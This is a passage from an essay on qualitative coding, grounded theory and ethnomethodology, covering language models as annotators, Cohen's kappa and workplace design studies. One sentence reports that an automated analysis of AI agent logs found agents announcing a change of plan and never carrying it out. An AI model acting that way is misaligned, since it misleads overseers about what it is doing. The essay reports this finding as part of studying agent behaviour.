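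### Which questions each approach can answer

A government that wants to know which occupations to watch, or whether AI use is spreading from programmers to clerks, needs to sort many conversations using the same list of tasks. Some conversations will be matched badly, but the results can still show large differences and changes if the errors stay roughly constant. Eight students are too few to show how common anything is, but even a large sample of labelled messages can't show what people had to do to get a usable answer, why they wanted it, or whether their job has changed.

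The second set of questions may be more urgent for an employer. Suppose Nadia's company sees from its records that she often uses ChatGPT for financial calculations, and sends her on an accounting course. She may already know how to calculate overtime, and spend most of her time cleaning up spreadsheets and checking totals. Someone who sat with her for a morning would notice this, but couldn't tell whether other small companies have the same problem.

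The Paris study could also help improve the labels. Researchers could add a label for messages that correct an earlier answer and count how often people in different occupations send them. Nadia's two corrections would no longer look like two extra calculations. But her check against last month's payslips would still be missing, because she did it on paper.

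## Can language models do the coding?

A researcher who wanted to count corrections like Nadia's across a million messages would have to have a language model read them, as the AI companies do when they match conversations to O*NET tasks. The easiest job to hand over is applying an existing code. A model can also propose codes after reading the data, or attempt Glaser's whole procedure, including comparison, writing memos and deciding what to examine next. In each case, categories can come from outside the data, through whoever wrote the prompt or through the model's training, which affects what it picks out and how it labels things.

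### Applying a fixed list of codes

To code text with a language model, a researcher gives it the text and a definition of each code, and asks which codes apply. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The models had to record 121 features, such as whether the ritual was a funeral and whether people danced in unison. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of human experts, using a score from 0 to 1 called F1. A model gets a high F1 only if it finds most of the features that are present and seldom reports ones that aren't.

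On the main set of 115 features, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B tied for the best score, 0.41. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39, GPT-5 Nano 0.37, and two small models from Meta and Alibaba below 0.25. The best models scored above 0.60 on a ritual's function and on movements such as dancing, which anthropologists usually state outright. They scored below 0.30 on psychological discomfort and emotional arousal, which a reader has to infer. On the other six features, which concerned people singing, praying or moving in unison, the best average was 0.54. Human coders tended to miss features, whereas most models reported features that were absent, especially in long texts.

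These scores warrant some caution. A single expert coded nearly all of the 115 features, so a model that disagreed may sometimes have been right. The prompts gave definitions but no detailed examples, and all seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

Stronger models did better in later tests. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one concept from each of 14 political science studies, such as negative campaigning, and applied it to 100 texts per study. They coded the texts themselves and compared their coding with that of 13 models. All but the oldest model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another, and the models disagreed mostly over texts that also divided the humans. The three researchers had deliberately not trained together, so a practised team might have set a higher standard. They had also drafted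 the definitions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested. They checked the drafts against the original articles, but a model's wording can still enter a study this way before any coding starts.

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, set a harder task, with 72 codes for what schoolteachers ask an AI assistant to do. Three trained people and five models coded 2,560 messages. An education expert then compared pairs of codings without knowing who had produced them. The expert chose the human's coding over the model's in 51.5% of comparisons between the two, which is indistinguishable from chance. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with humans, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 won only 37%.

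The results varied widely between codes. When only the models or only the humans had applied "Inquiry and Deep Questions", the expert endorsed 65% of the models' uses and 23% of the humans'. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adjusting support to students' levels, the figures were 27% for models and 86% for humans. Liu and colleagues think the models did badly on such codes because a coder has to infer an intention that the teacher hasn't stated. Only one expert judged the pairs, and another might have agreed with the humans more often.

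Neither test used long accounts of unfamiliar rituals, so we still don't know how well the newer models would code those. But 0.41 is a poor guide to how well they code short texts with clear definitions. Bad categories are a separate problem, because a code such as "resisting unpaid work" doesn't become sounder when a model applies it exactly as a sociologist would.

### Proposing codes

Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, gave eight models the same interviews from one organisation and asked each to write a codebook. The interviews covered six topics, three of them about AI, with 15 interviews per topic. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 codes per topic, while Anthropic's Fable 5 and DeepSeek's v4-pro averaged about 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for working hours, the causes of the workload, time for recovery, and stress. GPT-4.1 had three codes, none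 of them for recovery, so an employer relying on its codebook might never learn how many people had talked about needing a rest.

Each model wrote only one codebook per topic, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The prompt also set much of the codebooks' structure in advance. It limited each one to at most six broad categories, with up to five codes in each, and included an instruction to make the codes overlap as little as possible.

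It also left out the interviewer's questions, explaining that the models would see only the respondents' turns "because only they carry content". Both ethnomethodologists and their critics would object to this. Schegloff complained that Wetherell had overlooked the interviewer, but her transcript did include him. Crabtree noticed that visitors to the caravan were talking about the present because he could see they had been asked about the future. Without the question, "It already has it" would be nearly meaningless.

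Models sometimes propose categories similar to those people propose. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.4 and five people each coded answers from a survey of European doctoral students. The model's groupings resembled the humans' almost as closely as the humans' resembled one another's. But open answers to a survey question are easier to group than interviews, because the question has already narrowed the subject.

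### Grouping first and naming afterwards

Some systems group similar texts before anyone has named a category. An early example is LLooM, which Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) described in *Concept Induction*. A model first reduces each text to a few short bullet points. Software turns each bullet point into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups those with similar numbers. Another model then looks for patterns within each group, names them and writes a test for each, such as "Does the example dismiss or invalidate women's fears, concerns, or experiences?" The system applies these tests to all the texts and can repeat the process on those that fit no specific pattern.

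LLooM works in repeated rounds, an idea taken from qualitative coding. It also lets the analyst add a "seed", such as "social issues", to steer the model towards a subject. So the analyst can supply a category at the start and get back more detailed versions of it.

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) works in a similar way on conversations with Claude. A model answers a question about each conversation in at most two sentences. Software groups the answers, and another model names each group after comparing 50 answers from inside it with 50 from just outside it. On almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time.

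Clio works without a list of tasks like O*NET's. But to find out how people used Claude, Tamkin and colleagues had Clio answer, for each conversation, what task the model was being asked to perform, and they started each answer with the words "The task is to". Clio would have described Charlotte, the student who got nervous before phone calls, as someone who wanted a script. The name of her group would have come from the data, but the assumption that every conversation contains a task came from the prompt.

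Later systems differ in how much they leave to the model. *Taxi* (2026), which analyses the records of AI agents, lets an agent keep splitting and merging groups until they seem distinct. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) has the model name one group at a time and shows it the names it has already given, so the result may depend on the arbitrary order in which the groups are named. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) studied system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user writes anything. The researchers kept more control by seeding LLooM with themes they had already found by hand.

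These systems can produce a category that no participant used and no researcher chose. The category is no less imposed because nobody had a favourite theory to defend, since people chose the question, the clustering method and the length of the names, and the model's training largely determined the rest. These influences are also harder to see than a sociologist's. Critics could tell that Strauss's codes for the cardiac nurse reflected the sociology of work, but hardly anyone could say why two bullet points ended up with similar numbers. Grouping similar sentences also can't establish whether the participants were acting on the category, which is Schegloff's test.

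### Automating constant comparison

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, tried to automate the whole method. Their system, AutoTraceGT, studies logs of AI agents doing tasks such as fixing software or shopping on a test website. One model codes each log section by section, attaching a quotation to every code and carrying a memo from one section to the next. A second model groups the codes into categories and describes how they are related. A third compares these categories with the existing codebook and decides whether to add, merge, split or flag them. The system stops coding after two rounds in a row with almost no additions, then builds a theory around one core category.

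Human experts had already listed the types of failure in logs from three of the benchmarks. AutoTraceGT found between 73% and 91% of these types, as judged by another model. It also found types missing from the experts' lists, such as agents announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out.

This is a useful result, and it could save a lot of labour. Cannavale and colleagues, who interviewed people building AI agents, each spent about 30 hours on coding and theory-building. But the claim that AutoTraceGT reached saturation is weaker than it looks. The system merges a new category into an old one whenever they are compatible, so it would tend to stop adding categories even if the logs still contained something new. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping rule is not identical to saturation as grounded theorists understand it.

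The system also adds its own categories. It uses the benchmark's results to mark each category as belonging to successful attempts, failed ones or both. In the last step, it arranges the categories as conditions, contexts, strategies and consequences, which is close to the scheme that Glaser accused Strauss and Corbin of forcing on their data.

Theoretical sampling is the hardest part to automate. AutoTraceGT chooses each new batch from a fixed pool of logs, whereas Jane Hood, who studied wives returning to work, had to collect new data by interviewing their husbands. A system limited to a fixed pool of interviews with wives could not have done this. A language model's analysis of those interviews might well have shown that the husbands mattered, and a model might even have conducted the new interviews, since one conducted all the interviews in Tamme and colleagues' study.

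### Measuring and interpreting

Some grounded theorists have a more basic objection to using computers in this way. In 2017, the sociologist Laura Nelson set out *computational grounded theory*, in which a computer finds patterns in a large collection of texts, the researcher reads some of the texts closely to interpret them, and the computer then checks how well the patterns hold. Nelson wrote that this method can "measure meaning", and that grounded theory had always aimed to do so. Friese disagrees in *Interpretivism and AI* (2026). She learned grounded theory from Adele Clarke, a student of Strauss, for whom coding was a way to interpret what people were doing. Counting how often something appears is a different activity, and she thinks using "interpretive" for both changes the word's meaning.

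Friese thinks that studies of social media probably need some measurement, but she worries that researchers who blur the difference will design poor studies. She also asks which version of grounded theory guides the AI features of ATLAS.ti, a program for qualitative analysis that now suggests codes. As an alternative, she describes a project by Noortje Marres on YouTube videos of people testing self-driving cars. Marres's group mapped a few videos by hand, analysed many more partly by computer, and then examined how YouTube had affected the results.

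She is right that the two activities differ. We could find "locating the fault" in 12% of meetings and still not know how engineers locate one. But Nelson's method includes close reading, so a careful researcher could use it to interpret as well as count.

Models can also help in practice by pointing researchers to things they have overlooked. Lam and colleagues gave LLooM to researchers who had already studied a set of political posts, and it suggested a concept they hadn't noticed, attacks on the other party's positions. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people review the texts on which models disagree, because they are often ambiguous. In both cases, the researcher can check the lead by reading the text.

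Even a dubious answer can be useful. For *Synthetic Interlocutors*, Søltoft, Kocksch and Munk (2024) connected a chatbot to interviews about planned films and asked it for a new idea for a film about love. It suggested one about a pill that makes people fall in love. The researchers suspected the model had made this up, until someone recognised a real project and began describing the plot.

Contrary cases are harder to find by grouping. To protect users' privacy, Clio drops groups with too few people, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for identifying rare behaviour. The 85-year-old woman whose death the nurses considered a great loss would probably have gone unnoticed in a group about elderly patients. Giving a model the finished category and asking for remarks that don't fit it would work better.

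### Tracing a code back to what people did

An ethnomethodologist would want to trace any code to something the participants displayed. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of what language models do when users push them, required six model coders to support every code with an exact quotation. This is sensible, because anyone can check that the words are there. But a model could quote Ravi's "For every one?" exactly to support the code "resisting unpaid work", even though the evidence of how Dana took the question is in her reply.

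Many systems discard such evidence before the coding starts. Clio's two-sentence summaries leave out most of how a conversation went, and few of Anthropic's staff are allowed to look at the original. Søltoft and colleagues built another chatbot from interviews about cybersecurity at small Danish companies, and it lost similar evidence. In the interviews, people had searched for words ("What is this 2-factor thing called again?"), fallen silent or avoided the question, which showed the ethnographer how uneasy they were. The chatbot gave complete answers with the correct terms. It ran on a small model with instructions to be informative, so a stronger model might keep the hesitations if the prompt asked for them.

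A researcher could also give a model the whole transcript and ask, for each code, which later turn shows that someone understood the remark that way. Today's models can probably do this. For Ravi's meeting, a good answer would cite Dana's offer to limit the reading to unclear conversations and add that nobody mentioned pay.

A model may even have an advantage over a sociologist in interpreting technical talk, because it would recognize halving the learning rate as a common response when the loss goes to NaN. But to tell whether the engineer was admitting to a shortcut, it would need information about what the team had already tried, and the engineer may not have mentioned that in the interview.

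## How can a reader tell whether categories were imposed?

Readers of a published study usually see the finished categories, each with one or two quotations the researcher chose. Researchers can show in several ways how they arrived at a category, and each way exposes different mistakes.

### Following a category from the notes to the paper

A record of how the codes changed is probably the most useful evidence. Suppose a researcher codes Ravi's "For every one?" as "resisting unpaid work", then meets labellers paid by the hour who object just as much, and changes the code to "objecting to extra reading". Readers of her record can see that she revised her category in response to the data.

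Few articles include such a record. Suddaby explains that journals expect articles to present data collection first and analysis second, so grounded theorists describe their work in that order even though they moved back and forth between the two. He adds that most researchers would find a faithful account incomprehensible. Even if that is true of the full account, a list of the main changes and the reasons for them would fit in an appendix.

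*Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) publishes part of this history. In the first round, four of eight categories failed a test of agreement between coders, so the researchers amended their codebook (the list of codes and definitions) and coded again. This shows readers which definitions were unclear. But a clearly defined category would have passed the first round even if it was foreign to the setting. A record also can't reveal an assumption the researcher never questioned. For example, a researcher who interprets every question as resistance may keep a tidy record of increasingly specific kinds of resistance.

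Labels in the participants' own words are easier to check, because the words should appear in the quotations. Readers can also check how many people used them. Engdahl heard "hack" at several computer vision laboratories. In the Paris study of students using chatbots, "silly work" was Charlotte's expression. *Configuration Work* reports that other students had described similar uses in their private logs before she named them. One was Constance, an economist who found programming intimidating and regained some confidence with ChatGPT's help. She might not think that was silly, so one participant's label can misdescribe another's experience.

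Researchers can also search for contrary cases, meaning incidents that should fit the category but don't. To test "resisting unpaid work", they could look at a meeting where Dana proposes *less* reading. If the labellers question that proposal just as often, they probably question any change, and the category is wrong.

A contrary case often only limits where a category applies. The Paris researchers use "cluttering" for the extra work of writing prompts and checking answers, but Constance said that even vague prompts usually worked when she needed help with LaTeX, a typesetting system. The researchers read the students' prompts and found them hasty and full of typos, which supports her account. The extra work seems to arise mainly when an answer is poor or hard to judge.

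If a paper reports no contrary cases, the category may fit the data very well, or the researcher may not have looked for any. Readers can try to imagine an exception. If they can't, the category is probably too broad to tell them much.

### Showing the draft to participants

Many researchers ask participants to review draft findings, a practice usually called member checking. Alcaras and Ricci sent draft texts to the eight Paris students to annotate, then met them for a group discussion. Asking for written comments first was sensible because students could object before they heard what the others thought.

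The article says that the students could contest or extend the interpretations, but not what they contested or what the researchers changed as a result. Readers therefore can't tell whether any student objected to a concept that the researchers kept, such as "desaturation". A short list of the changes would have been more informative than the description of the session.

Participants who approve a draft may be wrong or just polite. The students had been working with the researchers for months, and people readily accept vague or flattering descriptions. It would help to also offer participants a rival explanation, such as that routine tasks get duller with time anyway.

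Participants can also reject a finding that is true. Alcaras and Ricci point out that many workers hide or play down their use of AI because others may consider it lazy, unethical or a sign of incompetence. Suppose a researcher finds that junior lawyers send clients chatbot text almost unchanged. The lawyers read her draft and insist that they always revise the text thoroughly before sending it. If the chat logs match the emails they sent, she should keep the finding, and she has also learned from their objection what they think they ought to be doing.

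She can't dismiss every objection like this, or participants could never correct her. If she had written that the lawyers were ashamed of using a chatbot, the logs couldn't show whether she was right, and the lawyers' denial would be strong evidence against her claim, although she might ask them again in private. If she had blamed the firm's billing targets, the lawyers might not know whether she was right, and she would have to compare the firm with others that set different targets.

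Grounded theorists disagree about how much participants' approval of a theory matters. *Grounded theory in software engineering research* explains that one of Charmaz's criteria for a good theory is that it makes sense to participants. Glaser's criteria are that the theory fits the data, explains or predicts what happens, is relevant to what people are doing, and can change when new data appear. A theory could meet all of Glaser's criteria even if participants disliked it.

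To test for theoretical imperialism, the researcher should ask participants whether they were doing what the category describes, not whether they like the wording. Ravi might agree that he was "objecting to extra reading", even though he would never use those words. If he said he only wanted to know how many conversations Dana meant, the researcher would need a good reason to keep the category.

### Checking the data directly

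Crabtree defended his selective analysis partly by pointing out that anyone could read his transcripts. Readers seldom have access to a study's transcripts. *Open Science Practices by Early Career HCI Researchers* (2024) cites a survey of authors at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, in which sharing data was very uncommon, and a study in which only 2% of CHI papers shared their interview protocols. Researchers often have to keep transcripts private, but they have less excuse for withholding the questions. Alcaras and Ricci published their full set of exercises as a 120-page book.

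Readers can tell from the interview questions alone whether the researcher supplied a category before anyone had answered, as Cannavale and colleagues may have done. If they also have the transcripts, they can look for contrary cases that the paper left out and read what came before and after each quotation. But the transcripts won't include what people said outside the interviews, such as in the labellers' group chat.

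### Cohen's kappa

Another common check is to have two people code the same data separately and calculate how often they agree. The simple percentage can be misleading, because two coders will sometimes agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used the code at random, but as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

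In an invented example, two sociologists read 100 remarks by labellers and decide whether each is a case of "resisting unpaid work".

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| First coder: no | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 25 + 55 = 80 of the 100 remarks, so $p_o$ is 0.80. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the remarks and both say no to 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, so $p_e$ is 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

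On a widely used scale from 1977, this is "moderate" and anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) points out that the scale's creators called it "clearly arbitrary".

Kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree. In the second round of *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, the coders agreed about one category on 93.3% of 30 items, but kappa was only 0.474. These figures fit a table in which both coders applied the category to 27 items, neither applied it to one, and they disagreed about two. When almost every answer is yes, chance agreement is very high, so two disagreements are enough to lower kappa sharply. For categories this common, the researchers used the raw percentage instead of kappa to test agreement. Readers can judge such results better with the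 whole table.

The disagreements are often more informative than the score. In the invented example, the second coder saw resistance in 15 remarks where the first did not. If most of these were questions like Ravi's, the sociologists would learn that their code depends on guessing why somebody asked.

### Perfect agreement on a foreign category

The two sociologists could remove the disagreement by adopting a stricter rule that counts any question from a labeller about a proposed change as resisting unpaid work. On rereading the remarks, they would both say yes to the same 35 and no to the other 65, giving a kappa of 1. But the 35 would include a labeller's question about which day the change would start, and perhaps nobody at the firm would recognise any of the 35 as resistance.

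Kappa only measures whether coders apply a code in the same way. Díaz, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering*, favour measuring agreement, but they cite a modest argument for it, that researchers "working within a common conceptual framework" can reach a shared interpretation. If the framework is foreign to the setting, the shared interpretation may be too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which includes a scheme for scoring papers on eight principles, treats agreement in a pilot as "evidence of scorability", not as proof that the scheme is valid.

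Agreement between coders is better evidence when they know the work. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how developers review code written by AI, two researchers coded the answers to open-ended questions, one with more than ten years' experience in software development and the other with more than eight. If they agree about what a developer is complaining about, other developers would probably recognise the complaint. A former labeller would make a better second coder for Ravi's meeting than another sociologist. If she repeatedly rejected a category where the sociologist applied it, the category itself might be at fault.

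### The dispute in human-computer interaction

Researchers in human-computer interaction disagree about when a study needs a measure of agreement. McDonald and colleagues examined a sample of papers from two of the field's main conferences between 2016 and 2018. Of the 251 qualitative papers that described their analysis, 139 (55%) mentioned some way of reaching agreement, such as discussion, but only 32 (13%) measured it. Six of the 44 papers that referred to grounded theory measured agreement, and none of the 13 ethnographic papers did.

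They recommend measuring agreement when several people code different parts of a large dataset, when the codes are fixed in advance, or when the findings depend on counts. They think grounded theory rarely needs this check, because codes are only a step towards the theory. The same goes for a study by one researcher who has spent years in a setting, since nobody else could interpret the notes equally well. They also warn that insisting on agreement can push out marginal perspectives.

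If a paper reports that 40% of remarks were complaints, readers need to know that another coder would have counted roughly the same number. They don't need that assurance for an account of how Dana and Ravi settled one question, because they can read the exchange.

Reviewers often ask for a measure of agreement between coders anyway, usually called inter-rater reliability (IRR). Vitak's guide to answering reviewers of qualitative papers lists "You should calculate IRR" among the critiques. Some researchers refuse. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), an interview study that follows Braun and Clarke's thematic analysis, reports no scores because they "suggest a single truth exists in the data". According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), Braun and Clarke found that researchers often misuse their method by measuring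 agreement, or by writing as if themes simply "emerge".

Two coders can agree that Dana reduced the amount of reading without claiming that there is only one way to understand the meeting, so the objection about a single truth goes too far. Some interpretations are plainly wrong, and a second coder may notice. But Braun and Clarke have a point about their own method, in which the researcher's judgement is part of the analysis. Two good analysts could find different themes in the same interviews, and both sets might be useful.

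Halpin worries instead that teams reach agreement because some members have more power than others. For example, a doctoral student might give up a good interpretation because her supervisor prefers another. Teams can partly guard against this by having members code separately before any discussion, or by publishing the original disagreements.

The dispute continues in *Performing Rigor* (McDonald and Seberger, 2026), which analysed 919 publications that cite the 2019 guidelines. It found recurring cases of a commitment to interpretation alongside expectations about coding, agreement and validation. McDonald and Seberger would prefer researchers to explain how they came to understand their material, which is close to asking for a record of how the codes changed.

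### How much do published papers disclose?

Readers can use these checks only if papers describe what the researchers did. For *Grounded theory in software engineering research*, Stol, Ralph and Fitzgerald examined 98 journal articles and found that only 16 (16%) gave a comprehensive account of their procedures. Forty-six of the articles only borrowed techniques from grounded theory, but even among the 52 that claimed to use the method, the share was only 31%.

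Of those 52, 18 gave no details. Thirty gave significant details, but only 13 of these mentioned constant comparison and only 12 mentioned memos. Some researchers may have written memos without saying so, although Stol and colleagues chose journal articles partly because they have more room than conference papers. In several studies, the researchers started with "seed categories" chosen in advance, which readers can easily recognise as forcing if the paper mentions it.

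That review covers articles published up to early 2015. Díaz and colleagues found 49 software engineering studies from 2016 on that combined grounded theory with a measure of agreement between coders. In 21 of them, the researchers mentioned grounded theory only superficially, to justify their coding. Only five studies reported the minimum score the researchers would accept, and only eight reported which data the coders had both coded. Without knowing which data they both coded, readers can't tell whether a high score came from a fair sample or a few easy cases.

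These figures can't show whether reporting has improved since 2016, because Díaz and colleagues included only studies that measured agreement. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a study of reproducibility, still cites the older count of 16 out of 98.

A score can help researchers revise their categories. In one of the 49 studies, two researchers separately coded a sample of the data and got a kappa of only 0.55. They discussed their disagreements, revised the codebook and coded a new sample, where kappa rose to 0.71. Because the sample was new, they could not have raised the score just by remembering what they had agreed about the first. Díaz and colleagues recommend measuring agreement repeatedly during a study, while the researchers can still change their categories, though most of the 49 studies treated it as a final test.

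## How can knowledge of a work setting shape tools and processes?

Unlike most readers, a designer can check a description of work by building something based on it and watching whether people can use it. Ethnomethodologists have advised designers since the 1980s, mostly in computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people work together using computers. They have usually based their advice on watching people struggle with a new machine or manage very well with an old one.

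### A photocopier and two control rooms

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of people using a large photocopier for the first time. An experimental help system was designed on the assumption that they had a plan, such as making two-sided copies of a bound report, and it displayed instructions for the next step on a screen.

The system could register only a few events, such as someone closing a cover or pressing the start button. It couldn't detect what the two people said to each other or where they were looking. Suchman transcribed the recordings in columns, separating the actions the machine could detect from everything else the users did. This let her find the moments when what users thought was happening differed from what the machine was doing. One cause was that the machine repeated the same instruction for each new page of a bound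 document. When a person repeats an instruction, it often means you got it wrong the first time, so users could start looking for a mistake they hadn't made.

In her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman argued that people use a plan as one resource among others for working out what to do, and the plan doesn't determine their actions. For designers, this meant giving a machine more information about what its users were doing, making the machine's limits clear to users, and finding substitutes for whatever it couldn't detect.

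Button and Dourish, in *Technomethodology* (1996), report that the book influenced many designers and demonstrated that the interface would inevitably fail its users because it didn't fit their working practices. Recordings of first-time users can't show that failure was inevitable, since people who use a copier every day soon learn what a repeated instruction means.

The British studies looked at people who already knew their jobs. Christian Heath and Paul Luff, who also studied the doctors' record system, observed a control room on the London Underground. A controller managed the trains, and an assistant sitting nearby made announcements to passengers. The assistant overheard the controller's calls to drivers and could start preparing an announcement before being asked. If a designer gave each of them a headset and a private screen, both jobs might seem easier, but the assistant would no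 longer overhear the calls and would have to wait to be told.

A team at Lancaster University studied air traffic controllers, who kept a paper strip for each flight and arranged the strips in racks. The researchers found that placing strips by hand made controllers pay attention to each flight and notice possible conflicts. This implied that an electronic version should leave some of the sorting to the controllers, even though a computer could easily do it for them.

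In both control rooms, the advice was mainly a warning about what a new system might destroy. Button and Dourish describe a print shop where nobody gave such a warning in time. Orders came in unpredictably, so the operators had informal ways of evening out the work between busy and idle periods. Managers then introduced software with a formal model of how jobs should flow, which prevented the operators from using them. The shop missed deadlines and needed a lot of overtime.

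### Requirements or concepts?

Button was an ethnomethodologist and Dourish a computer scientist. They thought studies of work settings had made ethnomethodologists good at criticizing technology but had given them little to say about what to build. A new system changes how people work, so a detailed account of the old way may soon be out of date.

Button and Dourish describe three ways for designers to learn from ethnomethodology. The most common is to work with an ethnomethodologist who has been in the field and can say how people there would react to an idea. Designers can also work from a written analysis of the setting, although they need to know some ethnomethodology to understand it. The third way, which Button and Dourish prefer, is to use concepts from ethnomethodology to rethink software in general. For example, designers could ask how people categorize one another and what this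 implies for the way any software represents individuals and groups. This question is broader than asking what a study of receptionists implies for a hotel booking system.

In *On "Technomethodology"*, Dourish and Button (1998) apply Garfinkel's idea of accountability to abstraction, the practice of hiding how software works behind a simple interface. When people work together, they instead act in ways that let others see what they are doing, which is what Garfinkel meant by accountability. Software could do this too, by showing enough of its workings for users to follow what is happening.

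Suppose someone saves a file to a distant server, and the screen looks the same as when she saves to her own disk. If the connection fails, she can't tell whether the server has all of the file, part of it or nothing. She would know if the software had shown the file leaving her computer and arriving at the server. Coding agents do something similar when they list the files they open and the commands they run, though their designers may have got the idea elsewhere.

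A concept like this is useful in more than one workplace, while a study of one print shop may be useful only there. But the concept leaves most of the design undecided. For example, a list of 400 commands would display what an agent is doing, but few developers would read it. Somebody still has to find out what a particular group of users needs to see.

By 2006, researchers who submitted fieldwork to the CHI conference were expected to end their papers with a section called "Implications for Design". Dourish (2006), in *Implications for Design*, objected to judging fieldwork by this section. Papers without it tended to get worse reviews, and a typical reviewer found the fieldwork interesting but couldn't see what it implied for design.

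Dourish thought this treated ethnography as a way of collecting facts for engineers, when its value lies largely in the analysis. He quotes the anthropologist Diana Forsythe's remark that an ethnographer is not a tape recorder. He thought it also made designers the judges of which research mattered, and left both the ethnographer and the people she studied outside the design process. He also cites another researcher, Yvonne Rogers, on how ethnographers sometimes go from description to recommendation without support from the analysis. For instance, a researcher might describe in detail how nurses use a whiteboard and then conclude that hospital software should "support awareness", a recommendation she could have made without visiting the ward.

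Dourish is right that a list of implications is a poor test of ethnographic work. Suchman's book mattered to designers mostly because it changed how they thought about plans. But a team with a deadline still has to make decisions, and if the person who knows the setting won't make a recommendation, someone who has never been there will. Dourish seems to have accepted part of this. He later explained that he had not been objecting to implications for design as such (Dourish, 2009). He was more concerned with how papers were written, especially how they played down theory and the ethnographer's own part in producing the data.

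### From mammograms to trustworthy AI

Two studies from 2022 cite Dourish's paper and make proposals, though both decline to offer simple design tips. In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) ask what doctors need from an AI system before they can trust it. They draw on three of their earlier studies of breast cancer care, some published about twenty years before.

The first was about how radiologists read mammograms in the British screening programme. Two radiologists assessed each woman's images and decided whether to call her back. They compared two views of the breast, measured features with their fingers, and ruled out harmless look-alikes such as specks of talcum powder. The first radiologist wrote a brief comment on a form, and the second could read it before adding another. On one form, the first comment was "new", and the second radiologist added that the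 cause was probably hormone replacement therapy. One word was enough because both of them knew how to read a mammogram and what the form was for. (Procter and colleagues call the two assessments independent, which is hard to square with the second reader seeing the first one's comment.)

In the second study, radiologists tried a computer system designed to replace the first reader. It marked suspicious areas but gave no reasons, so the radiologists had to supply their own. One looked at a row of marks and said they were "all on innocent things". Another had noticed that the system often marked flaws along the edge of the film. Over time, the radiologists built up a history of how the system behaved, which Procter and colleagues call its "biography". This history was useful, but it depended on what each radiologist remembered. The system showed no improvement in real use, and nobody adopted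 it.

The third study took place in meetings where surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and nurses planned patients' treatment. The responsible clinician summarised the case, the radiologist showed the images and the pathologist reported on the tissue samples. Anyone could ask for an explanation before the clinician recorded a decision.

Procter and colleagues conclude that an AI system has to do more than satisfy the person using it. A radiologist must be able to justify her decision to colleagues, and if the system gives her only a mark, she has to work out a reason for accepting or ignoring it. They make three main proposals:

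- Report the system's accuracy separately for different kinds of abnormality and different regions of the breast.
- Offer several explanations of each result, such as a map of the areas that influenced it, or the smallest change to the image that would have altered it.
- Keep a searchable record of the system's past results, the eventual diagnoses, and what clinicians decided and why.

The searchable record follows most directly from the fieldwork. A radiologist who distrusts a mark near the edge of an image could look up how often similar marks had turned out to be cancer. If she found no similar cases, she would have reason to be careful. Auditors could use the same record to see whether the system was getting worse. The accuracy figures also match how radiologists already judged the system.

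The maps have less support, because they show where the system found something, which the marks already did, while the radiologists wanted to know what it had found. Procter and colleagues say that explanations should refer to features that matter to clinicians, such as the shape and number of calcium specks, which is probably better advice than recommending any particular technique.

They blame the old system's failure partly on its lack of explanations. But the system also produced many false alarms, and a more accurate one might not need explanations. They reply that accuracy can vary between types of cancer and change over time, and that doctors would still need material to justify their own decisions.

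Later evidence supports the sceptics on one point. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The system gave each woman's mammograms a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read them, and it marked suspicious areas. According to results published in 2025, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings. So radiologists can work well with a system that gives them little more than scores and marks, provided it is accurate. The trial wasn't designed to study how the radiologists justified their decisions to colleagues, so it doesn't refute that part of the argument.

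### What annotators want from their work

Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, studied people who label data at specialist companies in India. Between December 2020 and July 2021, they interviewed 25 annotators, 10 people who managed annotation projects and 12 people who used the labelled data. Most of the annotators worked on images for self-driving cars, for example by drawing boxes around pedestrians.

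Wang and colleagues combine ethnomethodology and grounded theory. They describe their analysis as ethnomethodological and say they used constant comparison and repeated coding to avoid "theoretical imperialism". They were also "extremely cautious" about bringing in categories from outside the data.

Some of their findings clearly start from the annotators' own concerns. All 25 had studied engineering, technology or a related field, and more than half had hoped the job would lead to a career in AI. Employers encouraged this hope by testing applicants' programming, although none of the annotators had to program at work. Only one of the 25 had moved into data science, through online courses.

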